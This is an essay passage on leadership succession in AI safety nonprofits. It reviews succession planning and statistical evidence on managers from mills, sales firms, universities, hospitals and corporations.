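Organizations write leadership announcements partly to keep staff and donors calm. When Robinson got the job, Dalton thanked West and his colleagues for one of the best years in the history of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Two years later, in CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, Robinson wrote that engagement with CEA's programs had fallen moderately throughout 2023 and 2024, then grown by 20–25% in 2025. The two may have had different measures in mind, and Robinson had a reason to emphasize the recovery. Neither account shows how much the change of leader mattered, since FTX had damaged the whole movement.

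Outside reporting can give a different picture of a leader's departure than the leader's own statement. The chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, said on her departure that it was the right time for new leadership. According to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down*, employees had alleged earlier that year that a minister had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding unless it focused on defense. Few AI safety nonprofits get such press coverage.

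Some leaders leave without an announcement. Norman signed the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025) as managing director on October 30, 2025. His signature on an older notice, *Audrey Tang Joins Board of Trustees* (2025), now reads "fmr. Managing Director", but the foundation's *Blog* lists no post about his departure.

Failed searches are even harder to see. An organization that interviews for six months and appoints nobody has little reason to publicize it, and the candidates usually want privacy. Announcements therefore cover almost only successful searches, so readers can't reliably estimate from them how often boards fail to find a leader.

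### What a succession plan contains

A succession plan is a document that a board agrees on before it needs one. It should cover both a director who gives six months' notice and one who, like Dalton, has to stop immediately. AI safety organizations don't seem to publish theirs, but their experience and a few examples from other fields suggest what to include:

- Who takes over on the first day, what that person may sign, spend and decide, and when the board will review the arrangement.
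- How two people would divide the work. When UCEA, an association of university programs in educational leadership, hired an interim director and an interim associate in April 2026, it published a grid of their assignments.
- Who runs the search and who makes the final choice. The plan should also settle whether the interim leader can apply and whether the departing director has a say.
- A timetable and a budget. The New School, a university in New York, announced its president's departure in June 2023, named an interim in August, selected a search firm in September and posted the job profile in December. It planned to announce an appointment the following spring.
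- A written brief for the new director. The Canadian Museums Association's *Ensuring a smooth transition* (2022) describes one, along with regular meetings between managers and board members during the gap. At an AI safety nonprofit, the brief should cover when each grant ends, what the director has promised funders, and any unresolved problems with staff.
- What the departing director will do afterward, and for how long.
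- Who tells the staff and the main funders, and in what order.

The board also needs to know whether anyone on the staff could do the director's job. BERI has made preparing for that job part of its deputy director's role. A team of five may have nobody suitable. Its plan could then name a trustee to make sure salaries go out while the board decides whether to look for a new director or close the organization.

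## Experiments and statistical studies of managers in other fields

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of managers or executives in AI safety organizations, and one would be hard to run because there are so few of these organizations. The nearest evidence comes from weaving mills, customer service, sales, universities, hospitals and corporations. These workplaces' results are easier to count than a research nonprofit's, so each finding needs some adjustment before it applies to a team of 10 to 100 researchers.

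### Consultants in Indian weaving mills

Well-managed organizations tend to do better, but their success may explain the good management, because a profitable firm can more easily afford good managers. A randomized trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets help. In 2008, economists began one at 17 family-run textile firms near Mumbai, with about 270 employees each. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial and what the economists found when they returned in 2017.

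Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the trial and recommended changes from a list of 38 standard practices, such as recording quality defects and servicing machines before they broke down. At 11 randomly chosen firms, they stayed another four months to help make the changes. That comes to about 75 days of consulting per plant, based on figures in J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*.

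Compared with the firms that got only the diagnosis, these firms raised output by 9.4% and productivity (output for a given amount of labor, materials and equipment) by 16.6%. The economists estimated that each plant's annual profit rose by about $325,000, roughly doubling.

| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with five months of help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
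| Plants with the diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Both groups had dropped some practices by 2017, though fewer than the economists and consultants had predicted. After adjusting for each plant's starting point, Bloom and colleagues estimated the effect of the extra help at about 20 percentage points in both 2011 and 2017. A change of plant manager accounted for more than half of the practices that the fully treated plants dropped. Plants were likely to give up wall displays and daily meetings about defects, but none that had started preventive machine maintenance stopped it.

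The trial is good evidence that introducing basic management practices raises output where they are missing. Before it began, 93% of the treated plants recorded their defects, but none had a standard system for acting on the records. A nonprofit that files its receipts but never compares spending with its budget has a similar problem. Many of the mill owners hadn't heard of the less common practices or didn't believe the simple ones would raise profits. Luke Muehlhauser found something similar at the Singularity Institute.

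An organization with working finance and hiring systems has less to gain. Nobody has a list of 38 practices that reliably improve a research agenda. The economists tested practices rather than people, so their results don't show whether a nonprofit should hire a chief operating officer or pay a consultant for 75 days. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 17 firms.

The finding about departures probably applies beyond cloth-making, because new systems are fragile while they depend on the person who runs them. A nonprofit that has just rebuilt its operations therefore has reason to worry about losing its operations lead in the first year or two.

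### Good and bad supervisors

In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2012) studied how much managers differ from one another at a large service company where a computer timed every customer transaction. They had daily records for 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses from 2006 to 2010. Each boss had a team of about nine, and workers changed bosses several times. If workers generally sped up when they joined a particular boss and slowed down when they left, the economists could credit the boss with the difference.

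"The Value of Bosses" (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2015) found that replacing a boss at the 10th percentile of quality with one at the 90th raised a team's output by slightly more than adding a tenth worker to a team of nine. People who worked for better bosses were also less likely to leave the company. About a quarter of a boss's effect on a worker's output remained a year after the worker had moved to another boss.

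Few employers are choosing between a terrible manager and an excellent one, so a comparison with an average manager is more relevant. Replacing an average boss with one at the 90th percentile added about 6 transactions an hour to the team's output. A worker handled about 10, so the gain was equivalent to roughly 0.6 of a worker, which is still large for one appointment.

Lazear and colleagues also estimate that the average boss is 1.75 times as productive as the average worker, but the evidence for this figure is much weaker. They could measure how bosses differ from each other but not how a team would perform without a boss, so they had to assume that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th.

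The bosses in this study mostly taught and motivated people, and had little role in hiring or assigning work. The closest job in AI safety is probably research manager at MATS. A research lead also chooses the problem, and a bad choice can waste a team's year, so good and bad leads may differ more than these bosses did.

It would be much harder to tell which leads are good, though. Transactions per hour is a reasonable measure of customer service, but a researcher who writes twice as many papers may have learned nothing useful. MATS could at least assign research managers at random and compare how many of each manager's fellows finish what they planned.

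### Promoting the best performer

Many managers in AI safety began as researchers, so the Peter principle may apply to them. The principle, from a satirical 1969 book, holds that organizations keep promoting people who are good at their jobs until those people reach a job they do badly.

Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *The Peter Principle*, tested the idea with data on almost 40,000 sales workers at 131 firms. They chose sales because they could measure the revenue each person brought in and, after a promotion, how much that person's subordinates improved their sales. There were far fewer promotions than workers. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018) reports just over 1,500 promotions in an earlier version of the research, which covered 214 firms.

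A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among workers who became managers, those who had sold twice as much before their promotion added 7.5% less to their subordinates' sales.

Benson and colleagues found that among people who had barely made it into management, the better sellers were the worse managers. This can happen even if selling and managing skills are unrelated across the whole staff. Suppose a firm scores its staff out of 10 for each skill and promotes anyone whose scores add up to at least 12. Of those who only just qualify, someone with a 9 for selling has a 3 for managing, while someone with a 4 for selling has an 8. A firm could fix the problem by giving managing more weight when it decides whom to promote, without passing over its top sellers.

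Often sharing credit for sales with colleagues was a better sign that a salesperson would manage well, but firms were no more likely to promote people who did this. An AI safety organization could look for similar behavior, such as putting time into other people's projects.

Firms may promote top sellers because the prospect of promotion makes everyone work harder. Firms that relied more on commission and bonuses put less weight on sales when promoting. This incentive is probably weaker in AI safety, where Weronika Zurek argues that researchers often gain little from becoming leaders. Some technology companies let engineers advance without managing anyone, but that wouldn't help the researchers who took on management out of duty, because they weren't seeking promotion.

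The old and new jobs also overlap more in research than in sales, because a research lead still uses scientific judgment every week. Someone who moves from research to running a whole nonprofit uses it less and spends more time on budgets, hiring and donors, so the sales findings fit that promotion more closely.

### Researchers in charge of researchers

The best-known statistical case for putting researchers in charge comes from universities. *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (Goodall, 2009) followed 55 British universities through the national research assessments of 1992, 1996 and 2001, in which panels graded each department's work. Goodall scored the universities' heads by how often other academics had cited them, adjusting for discipline because a molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a prominent social scientist.

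Universities that had more highly cited heads in the early 1990s later gained more top-rated departments. The heads of the ten universities that improved most had an average citation score of 9.6, against 3.1 at the ten that improved least. In the study's regressions, a difference of that size is associated with about one and a half extra top-rated departments over nine years. From 1996 to 2001 alone, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance.

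Goodall tested whether successful universities simply attract famous scholars by checking whether universities that did well in 1992 had more highly cited heads in 2001. She found no significant link. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a university that was already improving around 1990 for some other reason might have found it easier to recruit a distinguished head. She describes the results as associations and accepts that she couldn't show that a change of leader affects performance.

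She also interviewed 26 university heads in the US and UK, who gave four reasons why scholars might lead better: scholars have more credibility with academics, they understand the work, they have met the standard they ask of others, and appointing them signals that research matters. These reasons are plausible, but heads who were successful scholars themselves would be inclined to believe them.

Other studies of British universities are less favorable. Breakwell and Tytherleigh (2010), in *University leaders and university performance in the United Kingdom*, studied university heads who served between 1999 and 2004 and found that factors other than the leader explained most of the variation in performance.

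Harrison and Freeman (2025), in *Who leads our universities?*, compared each university's league-table position when its current head took over with its latest one. Heads recruited from outside higher education did best overall, which seems to contradict Goodall. But only eight of the 153 heads came from outside, and the comparison left out anyone appointed too recently. An outside recruit, such as someone from a foundation, may also have been an academic earlier. When they compared internal and external appointments, external ones did better in one league table and worse in the other. Harrison and Freeman call the analysis exploratory, and it is hard to draw firmer conclusions from it.

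The same question arises in hospitals, with doctors in place of scholars. Goodall's *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* examined the 100 top-ranked US hospitals in each of three specialties in 2009. In cancer care, doctors ran 33 of the top 50 and 18 of the next 50, according to VoxEU's *Should physicians manage hospitals*. Across the specialties, hospitals run by doctors scored 8 or 9 points higher on the ranking's measure of quality. The study looked at a single point in time, so the best hospitals may just have been more likely to choose doctors.

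The pattern didn't appear in a much wider sample. See, Shreve and colleagues (2021), in *Do Hospitals Led by Physician CEOS Have Better Leapfrog Scores?*, studied 1,926 US hospitals, 139 of them with a doctor as chief executive, and found no association between having a doctor in charge and safety grades. Safety is only part of quality, and doctors as chief executives could still affect the advanced care that hospitals are ranked on.

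The person at the top of a hospital may also matter less than either side assumes. In *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, Janke and colleagues (2019) found little evidence that chief executives of English public hospitals affected their hospitals' results, even though some earned much more than others. The hospitals have 4,500 staff on average. In an article for VoxEU, they point to research in which heads of smaller public bodies, such as schools, did improve results. A nonprofit with 40 staff is closer in size to a school, and its director can talk to everyone in a week.

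In her university study, Goodall recorded an academic discipline for every head, so she was mostly comparing more distinguished academics with less distinguished ones. This limitation matters a lot for AI safety. Her results support choosing the better researcher when both candidates are researchers, but they are much weaker evidence on whether to choose a researcher over someone like Malo Bourgon, who rose through operations at MIRI.

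Her four reasons may still apply. A director who can't tell good research from bad will struggle to hire researchers or earn their trust. But a respected research director can supply some of that judgment, as Nate Soares could at MIRI. The university results don't show whether the expert has to hold the top title.

### Insiders, outsiders and troubled companies

For decades, researchers have compared chief executives promoted from within a company to those hired from outside. The main difficulty is that companies don't choose between them at random. Boards usually promote an insider to continue the current approach when the company is doing well, and are more likely to hire an outsider when it is in trouble.

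This can make outsiders look worse when they aren't. Suppose 100 healthy organizations and 100 troubled ones each appoint a new leader, and 80% of the healthy ones and 40% of the troubled ones do well afterward, whoever they choose.

| | Insiders appointed | Insiders who do well | Outsiders appointed | Outsiders who do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy organizations | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Troubled organizations | 40 | 16 | 60 | 24 |
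| Total | 120 | 80 (67%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |

Insiders seem to succeed far more often, although in this example the choice makes no difference. The bias can also favor outsiders if a researcher measures improvement instead of success. Outsiders may then get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway, because companies often do better the year after an unusually bad one.

Quigley, Hambrick and colleagues (2019), in *CEO selection as risk-taking*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that, once studies account for the company's condition, the advantages of insiders and outsiders roughly cancel out. They then examined how much results vary, using a main sample of 1,027 successions at small, midsize and large US public companies between 2006 and 2011. They counted as outsiders new chief executives who had joined the company within two years of their appointment. They compared each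 company's return on assets, relative to its industry, before the change and over the following four years.

Outsiders produced more extreme results, both good and bad. Quigley and colleagues give two main reasons. A board knows much less about an outsider's abilities and fit, so it is surprised more often. Outsiders also tend to make bigger changes, so misjudging them has larger consequences.

A larger review, *CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017), combined 60 samples covering 13,578 successions. It found that changing chief executive hurts performance in the short term, whether the successor is an insider or an outsider. In the long term, insiders improved performance, while outsiders changed strategy more and did worse. However, combining studies doesn't remove a bias that many of them share, and the older ones in particular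 may not have properly accounted for companies that were already in trouble.

The same caution applies to a newer Yale analysis, which Semafor reported in November 2025 and which found that outsiders did especially badly in their first year. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale cited earlier research suggesting that insiders learn the job in half the time, partly because they already know whom to trust. He may be right, but outsiders would also have a worse first year if they more often took over companies in trouble.

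The finding about risk is more useful to an AI safety nonprofit than the averages. An organization that is doing well has more to lose from a bad appointment, which is a reason to prefer a good internal candidate. If the organization will probably close anyway, a promising outsider may be worth the risk. Effective Ventures had both stark successes and stark failures with outside experts. This fits the idea that outsiders are riskier, but a handful of cases can't confirm it.

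An outsider may be new only to the organization or new to the field as well. Brigit Goebelbecker was new to the Cooperative AI Foundation but had worked at the AI Security Institute, so the foundation's trustees could ask their own contacts about her. A manager from retail would be new to both. Quigley and colleagues cite one earlier study that separated the two groups and found more extreme results among chief executives from other industries than among those from other companies in the same industry. The sample was very small, but the reasoning applies well to AI safety organizations, and it is another reason to begin with a trial period or contract work.

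Profit is a poor measure of a research nonprofit's success, and a change of leader is different when the departing leader founded the organization and was the reason donors gave. Studies that start from a list of successions also leave out organizations that never found a successor. When the economists returned to the Indian mills in 2017, one of the firms they had helped was closing. Its owner had died with no close male relative to take over, and his widow was selling the business, whose land was worth more as housing.
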